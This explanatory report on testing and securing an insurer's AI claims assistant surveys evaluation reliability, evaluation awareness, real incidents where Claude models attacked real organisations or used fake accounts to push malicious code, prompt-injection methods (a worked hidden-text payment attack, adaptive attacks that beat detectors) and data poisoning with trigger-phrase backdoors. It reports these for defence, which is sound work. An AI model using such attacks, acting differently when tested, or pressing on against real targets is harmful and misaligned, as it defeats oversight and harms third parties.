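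Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The new versions have to keep the meaning, which is difficult. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, which gives away two steps the agent was supposed to work out. The hint could hide any drop in performance caused by the careless spelling, so a person should check at least some of the rewordings.

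Automatic rewording can also leave claims out of a test, because the model may refuse to reword them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a test built from 53,966 benchmark questions. The model refused to reword 31 of them, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety rules. That share is negligible. But if an insurer reworded its claims this way, the refusals would probably be concentrated in claims about violent burglaries and fatal fires, where mistakes are most serious.

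How much accuracy an agent loses when a request is reworded seems to depend on the task. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can take only certain actions, such as changing a booking. GAIA contains open-ended questions that require web searches and work with files. When the researchers reworded the requests, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an agent that slightly misreads an airline request still takes one of a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different search. If they are right, the insurer can make its assistant more robust by giving it fewer actions to choose from.

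Strict marking may account for part of the loss on GAIA. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid scoring that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. Scores varied much less between wordings when a language model judged the answers. The insurer can largely avoid this problem by checking which payments the assistant made rather than searching its reply for the word "approved".

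*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests replacing words with synonyms separately from rearranging sentences, under rules meant to keep the meaning the same. An insurer could do the same to find out whether its system is affected more by customers' word choice or by their sentence structure. The paper also cites earlier findings that irrelevant information can substantially lower performance. This is a concern with claims emails, because a customer may write at length about a holiday before mentioning the burst pipe.

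Testers can also make the tools fail. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error. But in the study's published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the software ran that way, a fault that outlasted the retries reached the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). That is a much gentler test than one in which 20% of calls fail, and it may help explain why most models coped well. An insurer that copies the method should count the faults that reach its assistant.

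### Holding back whole families of claims

Testing the assistant on altered burst-pipe claims doesn't show how it handles a new kind of claim. To test that, the insurer can group its past claims by cause, such as burst pipes, hail, theft and spoiled food, and withhold one group from the developers, who write the instructions, choose the examples and adjust the filters using only the others. Testers then run the assistant on the withheld group. The insurer repeats the whole process, withholding a different group each time. If the assistant averages 95% on the groups its developers worked with and 80% on the withheld groups, 80% is the better estimate of how it will do when customers start claiming for something new.

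For this purpose, the number of families matters more than the number of claims. Suppose the insurer holds back ten families in turn and the assistant does well on all of them. Under the exact formula for a clean result, with n = 10, the assistant could still do badly on up to 26% of new families, even if each of the ten contained thousands of claims. This limit also assumes that new families will resemble the old ones, which the insurer doesn't know.

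The insurer can't keep anything out of the underlying model's training data, which probably included plenty of text about hail and theft. Published test questions have a similar weakness, because a model may have memorised them. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, on questions from a well-known benchmark in both their original wording and new wording. Accuracy fell on the reworded questions, which is consistent with some memorisation but could also mean that the models are simply sensitive to phrasing. The result is weak evidence about today's leading models, but it is a reason for the insurer to prefer its own unpublished claims to a public test.

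### Running the same claim again

A language model can give different answers to the same input. If the assistant has a 95% chance of deciding a claim correctly in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of deciding that claim correctly in all eight runs is 0.95^8, or about 66%. If it instead always gets the same 95 claims in 100 right and the same five wrong, it succeeds in all eight runs on 95% of claims.

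A test that runs each claim only once can't distinguish consistent failures from erratic ones, which need different remedies. If the assistant always fails on the same five claims, the insurer can identify them and send similar claims to a handler. It can't do this if the assistant fails on different claims each time. Erratic decisions are also unfair, since two customers with identical claims may get different answers.

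Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They measured consistency by calculating (2s − 1)^2 for each task, where s is the share of successful runs, and averaging the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. The measure deliberately leaves out accuracy, so an agent that failed every run would get a perfect score for consistency.

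All 15 models had low consistency by this measure, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever they could. The remaining variation can come from factors like rounding and the load on the provider's servers. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action between runs, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so upgrading to a more capable model may not make an insurer's decisions more consistent.

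A score combining agents' consistency, robustness and ability to judge their own success rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA over two years of model releases. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. An agent that passed all 26 could, at 95% confidence, still fail up to 11% of similar tasks. The researchers also ran each task only five times, and an agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has a 77% chance of succeeding in all five runs.

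Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench across all models, based on a language model's review of the transcripts. This finding is more relevant to the insurer's business because it concerns money.

### Declining and handing over

When a claim falls outside the written range, the assistant should pass it to a person rather than decide it. Some handovers need no judgement from the model, because ordinary software can send a claim to a handler if the policy number doesn't match, the attachment won't open or the amount is over $500. Such rules also catch some unforeseen claims, because they work even if nobody anticipated why a file won't open.

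Other handovers depend on whether the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Confidence scores that are accurate on average may not help with this. For example, an assistant that reports 95% confidence in every decision and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which decisions to check.

Suppose the assistant makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims, and the insurer sends the 200 claims with the lowest confidence scores to handlers. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, handlers get about ten of the mistakes. The other 40 stay among the 800 claims the assistant decides alone, so its error rate is still 5%. If the scores are good enough for 40 of the mistakes to go to handlers, the error rate on the rest falls to 1.25%.

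Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly better. Most models did somewhat better on GAIA. An insurer would therefore be unwise to use the assistant's confidence ratings to choose which payments a person checks, unless the insurer has tested this method on its own claims and found that it works.

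To test handovers, the insurer can mix claims from outside the range with ordinary ones and report how many of each the assistant passes to a handler. The insurer needs both figures because an assistant that passed on every claim, including ordinary ones it could have dealt with, would look perfect if only the out-of-range claims were counted.

### Models that recognise a test

Every result so far depends on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. It may behave differently if the model can tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside a network, to separate test prompts from ordinary prompts in six models. For each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on a measure called AUROC at the layer where it worked best. Given one random prompt of each kind, it would therefore rate the test prompt as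 more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models therefore contain information about whether they are being tested, but this doesn't show that they act on it. The probe may partly be detecting the style in which researchers write test questions. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that larger models are better at recognising tests, at least among the openly available models it covers. Some models also state that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, and often understood their precise purpose.

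If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the test will make it look better than it is. A larger test doesn't help, because the 3/n limit applies only to cases like those sampled, and obvious test claims are not like real ones. The insurer should therefore avoid obvious placeholders in test claims, such as the name "Jane Doe" or the policy number 12345. Running the assistant in shadow removes most such clues, because the model receives real emails in the same form as it will after launch. Once the assistant is in use, handlers can check a random sample of its decisions. If these are clearly worse than its decisions in the test, the model may have recognised the test, though an unrepresentative test is a more common cause.

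### Tests that reached real companies

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In each exercise, the model had to find information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached the three organisations. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

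The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while publishing malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed the software. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

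Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had acted on what the instructions told them. On 9 September it revised this view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also conceded that its claims in July were too strong to base only on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

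The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of runs that the first review had overlooked. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four.

Anthropic had tested these models before release, but the tests did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its bounds. Somebody could have foreseen such an exercise, but nobody had listed it.

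Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The experiment therefore can't show what they would do in a real system, so Anthropic is cautious about the result.

In a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. A lower failure rate alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

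The insurer's tests are far less dangerous, but they can go wrong in the same ways. If the payment tool is live when everyone thinks it is a dummy, the assistant will pay real money for invented claims, so a tester should try to send a payment from the test environment before the assistant does. The insurer should also be careful about using a second model to review the assistant's decisions. Anthropic found that one of its new automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A human or automated reviewer of claims needs the documents and the payment record as well as the assistant's explanation.

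SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that, in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to solve. It tried and failed to exit eight times, then attacked a third party's machine. The claims assistant could get stuck in a similar way if it tried to pass a claim to a handler while the queue was out of order. Testers should disconnect the queue and check that the claim waits and no payment goes out.

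## How does prompt injection work, and how far can it be prevented?

Sampling real claims won't show how the claims assistant treats a letter written to deceive it.

Suppose a customer claims $480 for spoiled food that his policy doesn't cover, and attaches a letter from a repair company. Under the signature he has hidden a paragraph in white text. It imitates a notice from the insurer's own software and claims that a reviewer has already approved the payment. The attack then takes five steps:

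1. The document reader extracts all the text in the letter, including the hidden paragraph.
2. The system assembles a prompt from the insurer's standing instructions, the customer's email, the letter and the relevant pages of the policy.
3. The model receives all this as one continuous text and treats the hidden paragraph as if the insurer had written it.
4. The model sends the payment tool a request for $480.
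5. The payment tool checks that the amount is under $500, and pays.

This is indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls "agent hijacking". Direct injection would have to come from someone who can type into the assistant, such as a handler who tells it to ignore the payment rules for her brother's claim.

Jailbreaking is a different problem, although the techniques overlap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the model's developer, usually to get harmful information, and a prompt injection as somebody else working against the user. A handler who coaxes instructions for making explosives out of the assistant has jailbroken it, but no claim is affected. The handler who favours her brother fits neither definition well, since she is the user and the rules she breaks are her employer's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6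 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI uses "direct injection" for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which would include hers. An insurer comparing suppliers should check which of these attacks a "robustness" score measures, because a good jailbreak score is little evidence that a system can resist hostile letters.

### Databases, tokens and confused deputies

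Programmers have largely solved SQL injection, a similar problem with databases. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that they may never solve prompt injection.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into an SQL command. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database run it, perhaps exposing every customer's record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database never interprets that text as a command.

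A language model has no such blank. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token from all those so far. The insurer can add a warning that the letter is only data, but the warning is just more tokens. David C concludes that attempts to teach a model the difference between "instruction" and "data" overlay that distinction on a technology that doesn't inherently make it.

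David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its greater authority for him. For example, a customer who can't make payments might trick an AI assistant that can into making one. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model, companies can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. He adds that a business that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have chosen a bad use for a language model.

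The argument gives better grounds for doubting that prompt injection can be fully prevented than for doubting that it can be made rare. A model that predicts tokens could still learn to ignore instructions in letters almost every time, just as models learned grammar without anyone programming the rules. Those who expect training to solve the problem are in effect betting that this reliability will become good enough. David C could accept that the success rate of attacks will fall a long way and still be right that nobody can promise it will reach zero.

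Someone could build a model with separate inputs for instructions and data, so that the two were no longer mixed in a single stream of tokens. This would probably stop crude commands, but it probably wouldn't work as well as a parameterised query. A database can store a name without being influenced by it, but the assistant has to use what the letter reports to decide whether to pay. The customer's hidden paragraph could falsely state that a reviewer approved the claim. Separate inputs probably wouldn't stop this, because a false statement is data, not an instruction.

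### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence by replaying attacks that worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one.

Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes several hostile texts, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. One version uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help, another trains a language model to write better attacks, and a third mutates texts and selects the best. The researchers also held an online contest with over 500 human participants.

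The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a subset of scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69% of scenarios and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that the insurer's customer lacks. They had plenty of computing power, and some saw a detector's confidence score after each try, whereas the customer learns only whether the money arrived. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so their figures aren't estimates of how often a fraudster would succeed. But the human participants often had limited feedback too, and they still broke the defences.

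### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text, or the system's output, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is easy to add because the main model stays the same. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors with a search attack, which got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, such as a company policy requiring one extra step. A detector strict enough to block these would also block many legitimate messages.

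Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 20 of the insurer's 20,000 emails a year are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails will flag 19 attacks and about 200 honest emails. More than nine in ten flagged emails will be harmless, so the handler who checks them may stop looking carefully.

Some detectors rely instead on attackers not knowing how they work. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material probably caused it. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. When given that information, the attacking program wrote text that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

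Detectors still stop lazy attackers, who may be most of the attackers an insurer faces. David C is more sceptical of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. He advises buyers to beware of any product marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection.

### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also try to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer to the model. For example, spotlighting uses special markers to show which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it.

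Spotlighting and sandwiching both did well against recorded attacks, which succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. Adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both, and contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One winning text presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Reminding the agent of the user's request doesn't help against this, because the attacker's action appears to be part of that request. Marking costs very little, so the insurer may as well use it, but shouldn't rely on it when deciding what the assistant is allowed to do.

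### Training models to rank instructions

A more ambitious approach is to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above any in a document. Early results were poor. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, succeeded 2% of the time when drawn from a fixed set and 96% of the time under adaptive search. StruQ, another such defence, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. The attacks on these trained models mostly worked by imitating higher-ranking instructions.

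The researchers blame the way developers trained these models. Training a model on a fixed collection of attacks teaches it to resist those attacks, but not necessarily others. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when new attacks were generated against them throughout training, and only to the kinds of attack generated.

OpenAI has since adopted this method on a large scale. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns alongside the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defending models earn one for both resisting it and finishing their original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a model could learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model,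 while human attackers succeeded in a small share of them.

Models trained this way have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. This is the best evidence for the view that training will solve the problem, and it makes the 2025 study a poor guide to how often today's leading models fail.

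It doesn't refute the study's argument, though. OpenAI measured these rates with automated attacks from the same GPT-Red programme that it uses in training, so they mainly show how well the model resists attacks of that kind, rather than new attacks devised by people.

### The vending machine

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had built for OpenAI's office. According to Help Net Security, GPT-Red practised in simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an item in stock to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

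The attack was authorised and the losses were trivial, but the agent was making real sales. GPT-Red could get the agent to lower its price to $0.50, the minimum allowed, but apparently no further. That minimum was too low for an expensive item, and one tied to each item's cost would have made the first two attacks nearly worthless. Preventing an attacker from cancelling someone else's order requires a different fixed rule, with ordinary software checking who placed the order before it accepts a cancellation. Neither rule depends on the model recognising an attack.

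### Designs that limit what the system can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted material, the system must make it impossible for that material to trigger a harmful action. They propose six ways to do this and apply them to ten kinds of agent, including customer-service chatbots, CV screeners and programming assistants.

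| Pattern | How it limits the model | What hostile text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted material | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
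| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading untrusted material, and ordinary software runs it | Change the content that the program passes along |
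| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request after turning it into, say, a database query | Influence the query |

The best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. The planning model writes its program from the user's request alone, and the system tracks where each piece of data came from. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes such designs as preventing untrusted content from reaching a consequential action. For example, a rule might let a document supply the text of an email but not the recipient's address.

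This protection costs some usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that all six patterns deliberately prevent agents from taking on arbitrary tasks.

The claims assistant could use a similar design for spoiled-food claims. Before the letter is opened, the planning model writes a short program that extracts the date, cause and amount of the loss, looks up the policy, applies the payment rules, and either pays the account on file or sends the claim to a handler. A second model with no tools reads the letter and supplies the three values. Ordinary software then checks that these are a date, a cause on a list and a number.

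The hidden paragraph can't add a step to this program or change the payee, but it might still make the second model report the wrong cause of loss. The customer could have lied about the cause in visible text, so the injection gains him little beyond hiding the lie from anyone who later looks at the letter. The insurer is left with ordinary fraud, which it already knows how to investigate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an agent that collects invoices. A malicious file can trick the agent into counting it as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved that by supplying an actual invoice.

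The design works only when the insurer can specify the right actions in advance, a requirement that *AutoDojo* also notes. No program covers the customer whose form wouldn't upload and who asks the insurer to settle directly. An unrestricted assistant might have helped him at once, but the restricted one has to pass him to a handler. Resisting attacks therefore conflicts to some extent with handling unplanned tasks, and an insurer that wants an assistant to do whatever customers ask will have to accept more risk from hostile customers.

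Companies that can't restrict an agent this much often ask a person to approve its important actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A handler who approves 200 payments a day is probably a weaker safeguard than a rule that allows payments only to the account on file.

David C relays a simpler rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a person's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a customer may submit a claim but not approve one, so the model that reads the customer's letter shouldn't be able to approve one either.

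### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Against a model ten times as robust, the attacker has to send about ten times as many emails for the same chance, which is a serious obstacle if a person reads them but hardly one otherwise.

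Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%. The most likely reason for the difference is that some targets are much easier than others. If attacks always succeeded in five of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. If every attempt in every scenario had a 5% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be over 99%, and the 63% reported for Opus 4.5 lies between these two cases.

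An attacker who finds one of the five weak scenarios can keep using it, which makes this result less reassuring. The averages also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts with added safeguards.

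An attacker who gets replies can also learn from them. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with direct attacks closer to jailbreaking. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits for single prompts to nearly 25% in longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Amazon's models, however, resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts.

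The insurer has some control over n. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool requests can give early warning. If the assistant tries to pay an account that isn't on file, the insurer could pass all further messages from that customer to a handler. A fraudster would then need a new policy, rather than just a new email, after every attempt or two.

### Success rates in late 2026

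Most of the comparable figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people attack AI models for prizes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They had to make an agent act on planted instructions without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. Government institutes in the UK and US and several of the models' developers helped design the contest, and staff from both groups co-wrote the accompanying paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

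Gray Swan turns attacks from such contests into benchmarks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results on one of these benchmarks, and OpenAI reports its own in the Astra system card. Gray Swan has since added results for newer models to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* includes some of these results. All the figures below come from tests that allowed 15 attempts.

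| Model | Who published the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, late 2026 | 94.3% |

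GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one document and 27.0% in another, perhaps because the sets of attacks or the settings differed, so nobody should rank models using scores from different publishers. Gray Swan's tracker also refers to a version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, so its results may not be comparable with older ones. Within the tracker, though, Nvidia's Nemotron, an open model whose weights anyone can download, failed about 40 times as often as the best Gemini model, and that gap is too large for differences in testing to explain. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. An insurer that runs an open model on its own computers to keep customers' data private may make hostile letters much more dangerous.

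Differences in reporting also make results harder to compare. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where higher is better, with a 31.5% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent before safeguards, where lower is better. OpenAI's score came from testing with known attacks, while the Claude figure came from an attacker that adapted during the test.

The figures also depend on who chooses the attacks. OpenAI's 8.5% comes from a curated set of 1,810 attacks, collected from contests earlier in 2026. Replaying them takes little work and treats each model equally, but their writers weren't responding to Astra's defences, which is the weakness that Nasr and colleagues criticised. Alice, a company that sells AI security, got much worse results from scenarios it designed itself. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reports that each of eight leading models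 failed most of 147 scenarios set in workplaces. Both Alice and the developers have a commercial interest in their results, Alice in alarming ones and developers in reassuring ones, so an insurer should give more weight to a test on its own letters than to either.

The optimistic case rests on results like Anthropic's for web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is an achievement, but by the rule of three, it is compatible with a failure rate of just over 2% in similar scenarios. That figure also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, and attackers have a strong incentive to try different ones.

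A public challenge in 2026 gave a similar result. People made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant based on Opus 4.6, and all failed. Willison (2026) takes this as a sign that developers' training is making attacks much harder. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next one will fail. The insurer could apply his test to each action the assistant can take. A wrong payment of $480 is a limited loss that the insurer may recover, but emailing a customer's medical file to a stranger can't be undone. The assistant therefore shouldn't be able to email files.

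## How does data poisoning work, and who can guard against it?

Data poisoning changes what the model has learned or the records that the system consults, so it can last much longer than a hostile letter, which usually affects only the claim it arrives with. Suppose a dishonest repair company wants the claims assistant to accept its inflated bills. It could hide instructions in every invoice, but the insurer might catch any one of them. If the company instead got a false sentence into the insurer's policy database saying that the insurer had approved its prices in advance, its invoices would need no hidden text.

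### Where planted data can enter

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example answers, and many developers then train it further on people's ratings of its output. The deployer may later connect the model to a document store, and an agent may save notes for its own use.

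| Entry point | What the attacker must control | How long the effect lasts | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Web text that a crawler collects and the developer's filters keep | Until the developer trains a new model, though later training may weaken it | The developer, or whoever compiled the dataset |
| Fine-tuning examples | Some of the examples | Until someone fine-tunes a clean copy of the model | The company that does the fine-tuning |
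| User feedback | Accounts or staff whose ratings feed into training | Until the developer retrains without those ratings | The company that collects the ratings |
| Document store | An entry in the store | Until someone removes the entry | The deployer |
| Saved memory | Text from which the agent writes its notes | Until someone deletes the note or it expires | The deployer, if anyone reads the notes |

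Almost anyone can try to poison a model's pre-training data, since it may include text from personal websites and blogs, but an attacker can't choose which pages the developer collects. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach. Developers often get examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could be among them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers have studied the practicality of this less. The insurer would create a similar risk if it fine-tuned a model on past claims, because its customers and their repair companies wrote much of that material.

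Poisoning a document store requires no model training. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which a very small number of planted entries produced a high rate of successful attacks. A planted entry takes effect immediately, but its effect stops as soon as someone finds and deletes it.

Saved memory can turn a single prompt injection into lasting poisoning. Suppose a customer emails his insurer that his branch always settles his claims directly, and the insurer's assistant saves this as a fact about him. The next prompt will still include that note, even though the email is gone. The insurer can easily read the note, but probably nobody will unless someone is assigned to do it.

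### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, the assistant's model might recommend payment whenever an email includes the words "cobalt heron ledger", and otherwise behave normally. The insurer's 3,000 clean test claims would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the phrase.

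Testers can't realistically find the trigger phrase by guessing. Twenty thousand common English words make 8 trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 22,000 years. Trying similar phrases doesn't help much either, since phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect in fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

General tests of ability don't reveal a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with the original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. Attackers want this result because a noticeably worse model would prompt an investigation.

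A trigger can be an ordinary phrase, such as the name of a common roofing company. The insurer's sample of real claims might well expose such a trigger, but honest customers would also set it off whenever they mentioned the roofer, with no further effort by the attacker.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest pre-training poisoning experiment up to that time. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker must plant more documents to affect a larger model.

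The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text at random points. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

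Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers tested this on 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

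A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor any of the models. With 250, the attack worked on all four model sizes, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Models of every size also developed the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest in the runs with 500.

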